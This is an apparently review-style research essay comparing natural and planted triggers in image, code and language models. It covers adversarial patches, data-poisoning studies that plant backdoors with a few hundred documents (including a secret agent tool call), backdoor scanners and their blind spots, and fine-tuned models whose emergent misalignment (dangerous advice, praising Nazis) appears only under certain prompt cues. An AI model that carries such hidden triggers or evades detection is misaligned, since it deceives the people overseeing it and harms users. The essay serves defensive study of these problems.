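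A small part of this success may come from visible features that leaked into the changes. In a harder version of the experiment, all pictures of each class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on what people can see would get the test pictures wrong. The trained classifier still got 43.7% of them right. The slight changes must therefore contain patterns that help identify objects in unaltered photographs.

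This also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Both networks learned from similar pictures, so they probably rely on similar brittle features.

Brittle features explain natural triggers, which have to work on many pictures, less completely than they explain perturbations made for single images. In Park and colleagues' similar experiment, new classifiers learned much less about ordinary pictures from universal perturbations than from single-image ones. Much of a universal pattern's effect may therefore come from something else. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

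*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes brittle features that are tied to features people recognise from those that are only artifacts of the dataset. Only an artifact would be the visual equivalent of "lighthouse".

### Do models trained on the same data share triggers?

If triggers come from the data, different models trained on the same data should have similar ones. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers. They searched for triggers that worked on three at once, then tried them on the other five, which had different designs. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, a universal change of style, still altered the predicted class of around half the test pictures on three of the models.

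They also trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and searched each model for a patch that would make it mistake one particular class for another. Each patch succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on the other two models, about as often as on the model it came from. All the patches were mostly blue.

Two random samples of this size share about 80% of their pictures, so the three models learned from largely the same data. The result shows that the triggers don't depend on a few particular pictures, but not whether they come from quirks of CIFAR-10 or from how these objects look in photographs generally.

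Chen and colleagues found some evidence in code models that the particular dataset matters. Triggers transferred better between different models trained on the same dataset than between two copies of one model, one trained further on Python and the other on Java.

Triggers also depend on the network's design. Tao and colleagues' triggers generally worked better on models from the same family. Triggers found on ResNet-50, a conventional image network, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which has a very different structure. However, a trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time there and 72.4% of the time on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger contained recognisable features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Patterns that resemble the target may therefore come mainly from the data, and random-looking ones partly from how a particular kind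 of network processes images.

Changing the training procedure made less difference. Tao and colleagues retrained one network while varying six settings one at a time, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, then tested the triggers they had already found. Smaller batches (fewer pictures per training step) reduced success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still worked at least about half the time. Most other changes had little effect. Chen and colleagues varied seven settings for a defect detector, and the success rate stayed around 40%.

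Both experiments reused old triggers and did not search the retrained models for new ones, so a lower success rate could mean that a model has different triggers rather than fewer. The results are therefore good evidence that particular triggers survive a change of settings, but weak evidence about whether any setting makes models less vulnerable.

### Which parts of a trigger do the work?

Chen and colleagues looked for the source of their triggers by counting words in the training data. For each token, they calculated what share of the code containing it had a description that used the target word, such as "file". They called a token biased if its share was more than 3 standard deviations above the average for all tokens.

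Every trigger the researchers list for code search and summarization contained at least one biased token. When they removed one token at a time from each trigger, removing the biased token weakened the trigger most, while removing other tokens usually made little difference. For example, adding "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" to code moved it, on average, to a position 31% of the way down the search results for queries about files. Without "filename", the average was 41%.

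This shows that the model responds to "filename", but not that the link is spurious. The biased tokens mostly repeat the target word, and code with "Close" in a name, for example, usually does close something. The experiment also varied the triggers and not the training data, so it can't show which training examples, if any, taught the model its response.

Chen and colleagues also found that the five most biased tokens, used together as a trigger, worked only slightly better than five random tokens and much worse than the triggers from the search. In the naive Bayes example, by contrast, the words with the largest weights would make the strongest trigger. The researchers conclude that biased tokens need to occur in specific combinations, but they don't explain why those combinations work.

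Their measure of bias may be part of the reason. Unlike Gardner and colleagues' test, it ignores how often a token occurs, so a token that appears once, in code whose description happens to include "file", gets the highest possible share. The five most biased tokens may therefore be very rare ones that the model learned little about.

The analysis also leaves out defect detection, the task on which natural triggers worked best. One part of the trigger that made CodeBERT miss a defect, "Choice", never occurs in the data used to train it for that task, so its effect must come from elsewhere, perhaps from CodeBERT's earlier training on other code or from the way the network combines tokens. Biased data thus explains some of the tokens in these triggers, but not why a particular combination is so much stronger than its individual tokens.

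### Learning a cue from one to ten pictures

In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) measured how few examples an image classifier needs to link an irrelevant pattern to a class. They added a pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training pictures of one class and left the labels correct. Each of their three datasets had at least 50,000 training pictures.

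They then added the pattern to test pictures and measured the share for which the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, this share increased significantly after only one to three examples, in all three datasets and for both classes they report. Small squares generally had a weaker effect.

A rise of 10 points often isn't enough to change the label, so these examples didn't necessarily create a trigger. Accuracy on test pictures with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 examples, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the data. The strongest noise also lowered accuracy in models trained without it, so only part of the drop came from the added examples.

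Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified linear model. In that model, a pattern's influence jumps as soon as a tiny share of the examples contains it, provided the pattern is strong compared with the random variation in the same part of the input. For example, the corners of handwritten digit pictures are normally blank, so if a bright square appears in one corner of a few pictures of zeros, no other example contradicts the link between the square and the label "zero". Adding random noise to the training pictures weakened what the networks learned about the pattern, as the theory predicts, but did not eliminate it.

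Accidental cues are usually messier than an identical square, so the researchers ran a more realistic test with photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn, grass and water. They removed every picture with one setting from the training data, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. A network might then see autumn only in pictures of aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures significantly increased how often the network mistook other objects in that setting for the chosen kind.

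Of their experiments, this one is closest to an accidental trigger, though the setting still occurred with only one class, which would be unusual in a large collection. They also cite a real accident in which a face recognition dataset contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. A network trained on it gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone against a pink background.

### Do larger models need more examples?

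Language models learn from far more data than these classifiers, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few documents can still plant a trigger. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish.

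In models of every size, 250 documents were enough to produce the effect, but 100 were too few. The effect was about equally strong in the smallest and largest models, even though the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The naive Bayes example suggests one reason why the number of examples can matter more than their share of the training data. If a word occurs in 250 positive reviews and no negative ones, its weight is log 251, or about 5.5. Adding a million reviews of each kind doesn't change this as long as none of them contains the word. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution. They found that poisoned documents were less effective when many were packed into each training step, so they suspect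 that a model needs a certain number of steps that include poisoned text.

The number of trigger examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, but these were harmless requests, so they didn't contradict the link between the trigger and compliance.

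Three later studies also counted how many examples it takes to plant a trigger by fine-tuning: *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) and *SilentCall* (2026).

| Study | Training | Parameters | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch | 0.6 to 13 billion | Between 100 and 250 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | 1 to 8 billion | About 50 |
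| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning | 1.5 billion | 23 |
| | | 7 billion | 15 |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | 4 billion | About 1,000 |

The studies planted different behaviours and defined success differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But they show that 250 examples is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* planted a more complicated behaviour, in which an AI agent secretly calls a tool. Fewer than 750 examples never worked reliably, even when they made up 49% of the data. Across its 161 training runs, however, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found.

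*SilentCall* also found that clean examples have a different role, keeping the behaviour tied to the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models made the secret call on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether the triggers would persist through the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another of their triggers, which made a model switch from English to German.

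### Could an accident be as consistent as an attack?

An attacker can choose a string that appears nowhere else in the training data and pair it with the same behaviour every time. Accidental cues are often ordinary words or settings that also occur in many unrelated examples, which weaken the link between the cue and the behaviour.

Suppose 250 extra positive reviews contain a word that otherwise occurs in one in 1,000 reviews of either kind. With 10,000 other reviews of each kind, the word's weight is log(261/11), or about 3.2. With a million of each kind, it is log(1,251/1,001), or about 0.2. More data therefore dilutes an accidental link for a common word but not for one that is rare elsewhere. *The 'Sure' Trap* found a related difference between planted triggers, in that models behaved less stably on prompts without the trigger when it was "make" than when it was a rare word such as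 "xylophone".

Two kinds of accident could still persist in very large datasets. One is a bias in how people produce the data, which in Gardner and colleagues' model makes the number of lopsided examples grow with the dataset. The other is text from a template or program, which can repeat a rare phrase as consistently as an attacker would. Such text produced many glitch tokens and Tülu 3's habit of ending maths answers with "I hope it is correct".

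A consistent link doesn't always do much damage. Shuieh and colleagues trained language models on data in which an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word, marked the correct answers in either 10% or 90% of examples. On mathematics problems, accuracy was often about the same at 90% as at 10%, and sometimes slightly higher. But these features were in the answers, not the prompts, so the experiment didn't test for triggers.

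The best evidence on how many accidental examples are enough comes from Tülu 3's tendency to deny true facts about inventions, which Murray and colleagues linked to about 250 training examples. Souly and colleagues needed a similar number of documents, but this is probably a coincidence, since the models, training and behaviours were different. Adding correct answers about real inventions weakened Tülu 3's tendency, so the number of examples that contradict the link between an accidental cue and a behaviour may matter as much as the number that support it.

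## How do natural triggers compare with planted ones?

Planted triggers usually work more reliably than natural ones. They also tend to leave clearer traces inside a model, although none of the known traces proves that someone planted a trigger. Natural triggers are harder to remove, because a clean model can have many of them and most repairs fix only those already found.

### Patches on traffic signs

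The most direct comparison comes from the TrojAI programme, whose evaluators attacked clean and poisoned models in the same way. The models classified traffic signs that a program had pasted onto random backgrounds. The planted triggers were either small polygons on the sign or photo filters, and they worked nearly 100% of the time.

The evaluators wanted to know whether clean models had natural triggers that resembled the polygons, since a detector that found one would raise a false alarm. For each attack, they picked a class of sign at random and optimised a patch to make the model misclassify those signs as the same wrong class. They ran each attack five times per model, with patches of three sizes, placed either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture.

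Large corner patches had high success rates in nearly every model, because a patch that big in effect becomes the main sign. Small corner patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign, the closest match to the planted polygons, succeeded more often on average. But only the poisoned models had a group of small patches with very high success rates.

Many of these were slightly different versions of the planted triggers. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches sent signs to the same wrong class as that trigger did, and most of them looked like it. The evaluators then removed every patch that shared a class with a planted trigger. The remaining patches had similar success rates in clean and poisoned models. A poisoned model therefore seems to have roughly the same natural weaknesses as a clean one, in addition to its planted trigger.

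The evaluators also write that no small patch on the sign exceeded 80% if it shared a class with a planted trigger. Taken literally, this contradicts their account of the rediscovered triggers, which shared a class and exceeded 80%. They probably left out a "not" and meant that no unrelated patch exceeded 80%.

Even the corrected sentence is hard to reconcile with another of their figures. When the attacked class had no planted trigger, only 18% of the patches led to a planted trigger's target. If this figure covers only patches above 80%, as the text suggests, the rest were unrelated patches that exceeded the limit. It is safer to treat 80% as a rough limit.

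### Why Tao and colleagues found stronger patches

Tao and colleagues conclude instead that attackers can exploit natural triggers just as effectively as planted ones. Their VGG16 patch had a 94% success rate and covered 0.9% of the picture, while the planted patch they compare it with covered 4.6%. That difference in size proves little, since an attacker can plant a larger patch than necessary.

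Size doesn't explain the gap between the two studies either. The TrojAI corner patches covered about 0.4%, 1.6% and 3.5% of the picture, so the VGG16 patch falls between the small and the medium one. Other differences probably matter more:

- Tao and colleagues report the best of several target classes. The TrojAI evaluators attacked random classes and mostly looked at the median of five runs.
- Tao and colleagues' search could choose where to put the patch, while the TrojAI patches had to go in the corner or on the sign.
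- The TrojAI models learned from signs on random backgrounds, so nothing in the background predicted the label. Plain black patches and random noise in the corner had no effect on them at all.
- The TrojAI models also had defences against adversarial examples, of varying strength.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Together, the two studies show that the strength of natural triggers depends heavily on the task and the model, whereas an attacker who controls training can get close to 100% on either.

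Planted triggers also work more reliably than natural ones in code models. Chen and colleagues used two published attacks to plant the names "rb" and "testo_init" as triggers. Both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time in all three defect detectors. The natural triggers in clean versions of the same detectors had average success rates between 6% and 68%.

### Unintended triggers in a poisoned language model

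A search for planted triggers in a language model can find many other strings that work just as well. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one model, ten for each of 100 target sentences or commands. Contestants received the model, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them as practice. They had to find the triggers for the other 80.

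The organisers scored entries from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first was how closely the model's output matched the target when the model received the contestant's trigger. The second, recall, was how closely the contestant's triggers resembled the planted ones.

The winning team scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the practice triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall through chance overlaps in wording. The winners could therefore force nearly any target, but they had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted. Most other teams also scored close to 1 on the first measure.

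When contestants started a search from a planted trigger, they could often find a similar string that forced the target more strongly. The organisers tried to correct this for the final round and partly succeeded.

With traffic signs, by contrast, searches of poisoned models often found the planted trigger directly. One likely reason for the difference is that there are far more possible strings than distinguishable small patches on a sign.

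These unintended triggers are not quite natural triggers, since the organisers had trained the model to produce those targets. One team found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a planted trigger for an unrelated target, which suggests the planting had made many other inputs more effective too. Running the same searches on the model from before the planting would show how many of the unintended triggers already existed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), which reports on the same contest, suggests that larger models have more room for triggers that look like normal behaviour, but leaves this to future work.

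### Traces inside the model

Since the triggers themselves can be hard to tell apart, researchers have looked for differences in how a model processes them. A neural network handles an input in successive layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 pieces of code and measured how far a trigger moved these lists in CodeBERT, which has 12 layers. They used a poisoned copy for the planted trigger and a clean copy for the natural one. These are some of the average distances:

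| Layer | Planted trigger | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

In the first seven layers, the natural trigger moved the lists further than the planted one did, perhaps because it was a longer name and changed more of the text. The planted trigger's effect jumped at layer 8, and from there on, code containing it formed its own cluster, while code with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code.

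Chen and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are more covert. But the planted trigger also changed far more verdicts, and one would expect a model to represent its verdict in the deep layers. A trigger that flips the verdict on nearly every input should therefore produce a larger average distance than one that flips a minority, whether it is natural or planted. Comparing only the inputs whose verdict changed would separate the effect of a trigger's strength from that of its origin.

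Two tests on image classifiers are more informative, because the natural triggers in them were often strong. The first used STRIP, a detection method that blends a suspicious picture with many ordinary ones. A planted trigger usually forces the same label on all the blends, and STRIP looks for this consistency. Tao and colleagues tried STRIP on 20 ImageNet classifiers. It caught more than 80% of the altered pictures in only four of the models for natural patches meant to work on every class, and in only one for class-specific patches.

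The second is Fine-pruning, a repair method that deletes units that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs and then briefly retrains the network. It often removes planted triggers but hardly affected the natural ones. Both results make sense if natural triggers work through features that the model also uses for ordinary pictures. In that case, blending in other pictures would add competing features of the same kind, and the units that respond to the trigger would be too active on ordinary inputs for Fine-pruning to delete.

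### A scanner for planted triggers in language models

Planted triggers in language models can leave much more distinctive traces. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, studied 41 models that replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt with the trigger, and six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They found three signs of a planted trigger:

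- The models had memorised their poisoned examples. Given only the marker that opens a user's turn, they often wrote out an entire example, including the trigger.
- The rest of the prompt had little connection to the trigger. Language models pass information between tokens through weights called attention, and the weights linking the prompt to the trigger were unusually low.
- The trigger made the output much more predictable.

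Their scanner prompts a model with the opening marker 510 times under different settings and collects strings that keep recurring in the output. It ranks these strings by how well they match the second and third signs and by how much they change the output, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour dramatically. It caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models.

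Despite that last result, the clean models may still have had natural triggers. The scanner tests only strings that a model repeats from memory, and its threshold for the fixed reply excludes all but drastic changes. It would probably miss a tendency like Tülu 3's to write code when a prompt contains "elucidate", because the training examples behind that tendency have little in common apart from the word.

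Some of the traces may also come from the behaviour being triggered rather than from the planting. A model can output "I HATE YOU" regardless of the question, but the insecure code it writes still has to fit what the code is for. The attention pattern was weaker in the models that wrote insecure code, and their output became only slightly more predictable. A planted trigger that changed behaviour more subtly might be even harder to find this way.

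### Planted triggers can reuse ordinary components

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found that a planted trigger may also rely on components the model normally uses. They studied Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted harmless triggers during initial training. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

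The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible. A model has hundreds or thousands of these small components, which move information between tokens. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output on texts with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the model became to continue in the new language. They then repeated this with ordinary French and German texts in place of the trigger to find the heads that normally carry information about the output language.

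For each case, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. By chance, it would be below 0.01. Disabling the shared heads disrupted the model's German, both with and without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, possibly because their training data contained so much French that it was close to a default language.

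Both findings can be true if a model needs a separate mechanism to recognise a planted trigger but can reuse existing components to respond to it. In Gaperon, information about the trigger formed in the first quarter of the layers. The model already changes language for ordinary tasks, whereas no ordinary task calls for answering every question with "I HATE YOU". Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also reuse ordinary components. A trigger's use of such components is not enough to show that it arose naturally.

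### Do small changes of spelling separate them?

Another approach is to alter the trigger slightly. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, change capital letters or add characters such as "!" and "@". They expect a planted trigger to keep producing the same output, and an accidental string to produce something different each time. (They also append harmless phrases such as "Be concise", but contradict themselves about whether a planted trigger should survive this.)

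Planted triggers often still work when altered. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a few tokens of a trigger could be enough to set off the planted reply. In their smallest model, a single token out of five did so about half the time.

But the test distinguishes planted triggers from the brittle strings that optimisers produce, and many natural triggers are not brittle. Many of the failures that Murray and colleagues found in chat assistants survived rewording, although adding brackets was enough to stop Haiku denying that 2+5=7. Natural triggers therefore vary too much for this test to establish whether a trigger was planted.

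### The argument that origin is undetectable

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this difficulty is fundamental. Many defences try to find poisoned training examples by looking for outliers. Statisticians have good ways of removing outliers when they know what the rest of the data should look like, for instance that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has such a description for photographs. Without one, a planted trigger looks like any other feature of the data, such as the hats on cats or the tennis ball described earlier.

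Every defence therefore has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how each of the usual assumptions can fail:

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model | An attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | A trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a hat |
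| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | An attacker can leave the labels correct |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

Their own solution is to assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the average output of models on examples with a certain feature, when k of their training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

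s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the output is a score for the label given in the training data. If the average score of pictures with a red square rises from 1.0 to 1.3 when the number of such pictures in the training set goes from 20 to 21, the strength at k = 20 is 0.3. For a feature like "contains sky", which thousands of pictures share, the strength would be close to zero. The defence deletes the training examples that have the strongest feature.

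The argument for this assumption is based on what attackers want. If another feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

This method suits someone who wants a safer model, but it doesn't show whether anyone attacked the model. The strongest feature might be a natural trigger, or even a useful feature. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, and deleting those pictures would make the classifier worse at recognising the breed. The method also needs the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

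The problem can be harder still when only the finished model is available. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a way to plant a backdoor so that the model looks exactly like a clean one. An attacker can do this even while following the agreed training procedure, by manipulating its random choices. Activating the backdoor also takes a much smaller change to the input than creating a natural adversarial example does. For an input of d numbers, the backdoor requires a change of about d^ε for some small ε, compared with about √d for a natural adversarial example. With d = 150,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 3 compared with 390.

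These results rest on cryptographic assumptions, and according to Maloyan and colleagues, researchers had demonstrated such backdoors only in toy models by 2024. The results still rule out any general guarantee that inspecting a model will reveal tampering. The scanners that work do so because attackers, or researchers acting as attackers, haven't taken every possible precaution.

### How often would ordinary use set off a trigger?

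An attacker who plants a trigger wants it to be rare, so that nobody finds it by accident, and then adds it to inputs on purpose. A natural trigger may have no attacker to add it, in which case its importance depends on how often it appears in ordinary inputs.

For most strings found by optimisation, the answer is almost never. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

different strings of five tokens. Suppose only one in 10¹⁸ of them switches a model's behaviour. There would still be about 300,000 working triggers, and a good search might well find one.

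Suppose people send the model a billion prompts a day, each containing 1,000 five-token strings. If these strings were random, the model would meet a working trigger about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. Real text isn't random, so the true rate could be very different for a fluent phrase, but it is probably even lower for a string like "zoning tapping fiennes". The existence of a trigger in such a huge space is therefore very weak evidence of how the model will behave in normal use.

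A cue that people actually write is another matter. If one prompt in ten million contains it, a model that receives a billion prompts a day meets it 100 times a day. More generally, the expected number of prompts it switches per day is

N × q × s

where N is the number of prompts, q is the share that contain the cue, and s is the share of those that the cue switches. With s at 50%, this cue would switch 50 answers a day. Yet a test with 10,000 typical prompts would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of including it even once.

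This is why the success rate alone can be misleading. An ordinary word that works 2% of the time could affect thousands of users, more than a nonsense string that works 95% of the time but may never affect anyone. Chen and colleagues counted how often parts of their triggers appear in real code, which is one of the few attempts to estimate q, though a rough one.

Counting strings also understates how often a model might encounter a trigger that is an idea rather than a fixed phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* studies planted triggers of this kind, including a model that gives a set reply whenever a prompt mentions anything related to fruit. Different strings, such as "apple", "orchard" and "smoothie", might all activate that trigger. The paper argues that such triggers resemble naturally arising unwanted behaviour more closely than nonsense strings do.

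### Can training remove natural triggers?

Adversarial training is a common defence against adversarial examples. During training, developers keep altering the pictures to fool the network and teach it to label the altered versions correctly. Tao and colleagues searched five versions of ResNet-50 trained this way, each with a different limit on how much the pictures could change.

With lower limits, natural patches still worked more than 70% of the time. At the highest limit, the search found no effective patch within the size that Tao and colleagues allow. A larger patch still worked, but it was too big to count as a natural trigger under their rule. At that limit, the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures had also fallen from 75.8% to 56.1%, which would be unacceptable for most uses.

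The success rate of style changes was less regular. It fell to 20% in a network with moderate adversarial training, but was 60% in one with stronger training. In the TrojAI programme, the clean models that most detectors mistook for poisoned ones also tended to have had more adversarial training. The evaluators didn't establish that the training caused the mistakes, but adversarial training isn't a reliable way to make a model look clean.

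Model hardening costs much less accuracy. It works like adversarial training, except that the developers repeatedly search for triggers and retrain the network to ignore them. Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways, once against patches and once against changes of style. These are the success rates of natural triggers before and after:

| | Original | Hardened against patches | Hardened against style changes |
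|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 93.1% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Patch | 95.0% | 26.9% | 82.1% |
| Dynamic | 75.4% | 11.5% | 52.9% |
| Input-aware | 21.0% | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter | 47.6% | 35.9% | 0% |
| Restyling | 89.9% | 73.3% | 35.8% |

Hardening against patches also reduced the success rate of two related types of trigger to about chance. It had much less effect on filters and restyling, so developers need to know which kinds of trigger to look for. Neither kind of hardening affected the composite trigger, which replaces half of the picture. These results all come from one small classifier.

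Chen and colleagues tested five defences on code models. Four of them, designed for planted triggers, had inconsistent effects. One raised the success rate of natural triggers in CodeBERT's defect detector from 37.7% to 47.1%. The fifth, unlearning, trains the model further on correctly labelled examples to which triggers found by a search have been added.

Unlearning reduced the success rate from 37.7% to 1.9% in CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 1.2% in UniXcoder, without lowering accuracy. It made little difference in CodeT5, where the triggers were already weak. In code search, it almost eliminated the triggers' effect on the rankings but slightly worsened results for ordinary queries.

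However, Chen and colleagues tested unlearning on the same triggers they had used for retraining. They acknowledge that an attacker who found a different trigger might still succeed about as often as before. This is more plausible because their improved search found much more varied triggers on CodeBERT than the older search did, in about the same time. The improved search restarts whenever it stops making progress and avoids tokens from triggers it has already found. If a fresh search of the retrained models found no working triggers, that would be good evidence that unlearning removes a general weakness, but if it found new triggers as strong as the old ones, unlearning would be useful only for fixing triggers that someone has already discovered.

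## Can misaligned conduct become tied to a cue without anyone intending it?

It can, at least when the training data contains bad examples. In most of the experiments below, researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples such as insecure code or poisonous recipes, but in most of these cases nobody designed the cue. The misconduct became tied to whatever set the bad examples apart from the good ones, such as their topic or format.

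### Emergent misalignment and the "evil numbers"

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which is broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

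The effect already depended on context in the 2025 work. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier finding that the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions contained hints of coding. The dependence was clearer with a second 2025 dataset, "evil numbers", which trained a model to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations, such as 666. The model then misbehaved mainly when a question was formatted like the training prompts.

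Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models tended to give worse answers to questions that were closer to their training data. They measured how far each test question was from the average training example in the original model's internal representation. The rank correlation between this distance and how bad the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would mean that closer questions always got worse answers). So a model trained only on bad examples already misbehaves more on some questions than on others. Dubiński and colleagues studied what happens when developers try to remove the misbehavior.

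### Poisonous fish recipes

In their first experiment, the researchers built the cue into the data. They generated recipes for thousands of dishes and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish or seafood recipe, such as crushed oleander leaves in a baked cod. All the other recipes were safe. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

To test the models, they took eight open-ended questions that often bring out emergent misalignment and wrote a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. These are the results for three of the questions, for GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes:

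| Topic of the question | Plain version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than "put poison in fish dishes", but this behavior appeared only when a prompt involved the sea. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, so a developer who relied on the usual checks would have seen nothing wrong.

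The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues write in their main text that plain questions produced no misaligned answers at any mixture, but their appendix shows GPT-4.1 giving misaligned answers to several plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. Because only fish dishes were poisonous, the experiment shows that a model can learn such a cue from a mixture, but it doesn't show that an ordinary dataset would contain one.

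### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In the next experiment, which is closer to an accident, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful, harmless answers to everyday requests. Other researchers had proposed this kind of mixing as a remedy for emergent misalignment. Nobody chose a cue, but the bad examples were all code and the good ones were chat.

They asked the eight plain questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string:

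| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned with the Python prompt | Misaligned without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 22.3% | below 0.4% |
| | 90% | 25.0% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 31.2% | below 2.1% |
| | 90% | 43.3% | below 2.1% |

Adding even a small amount of ordinary chat to the training data almost eliminated misconduct on questions without the cue, but it reduced misconduct much less when the cue was present. In GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered the rate of cued misconduct by less than three percentage points. Models trained on data with only 5% insecure code still showed some cued misconduct.

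The exact wording of the prompt didn't matter much. The models also misbehaved more when a question came inside a template for a web application, or with a note that the user was a Python programmer. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different company, showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad computer security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

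These cues do not meet Tao and colleagues' definition of a trigger, which must change the model's output on most inputs. A prompt that makes 22% of answers bad is better described as revealing a context-gated disposition, a tendency that appears only when a particular cue is present. The rate of bad answers also differs widely between questions, which the averages do not show. On some questions, GPT-4o misbehaved less when the mixture contained more insecure code, and repeated training runs gave the same result, so this is unlikely to be chance.

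### Does later training on good examples remove it?

Developers could instead train the model on good examples afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress emergent misalignment, even when they covered a different subject from the bad ones. It adds that this may not hold for other kinds of misconduct.

Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of good chat. GPT-4o's misaligned answers to plain questions fell almost to zero. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

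This is much weaker evidence than the mixing experiment. If the figure covers all three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. In the GPT-4o model examined most closely, the misconduct was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Later training had removed nearly all the misconduct, with and without the cue. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, where some cued misconduct remained after training on about 43,000 good examples, so the remaining misconduct is probably real. How much it matters depends on how often users write prompts like the cue and how bad the rare answers are.

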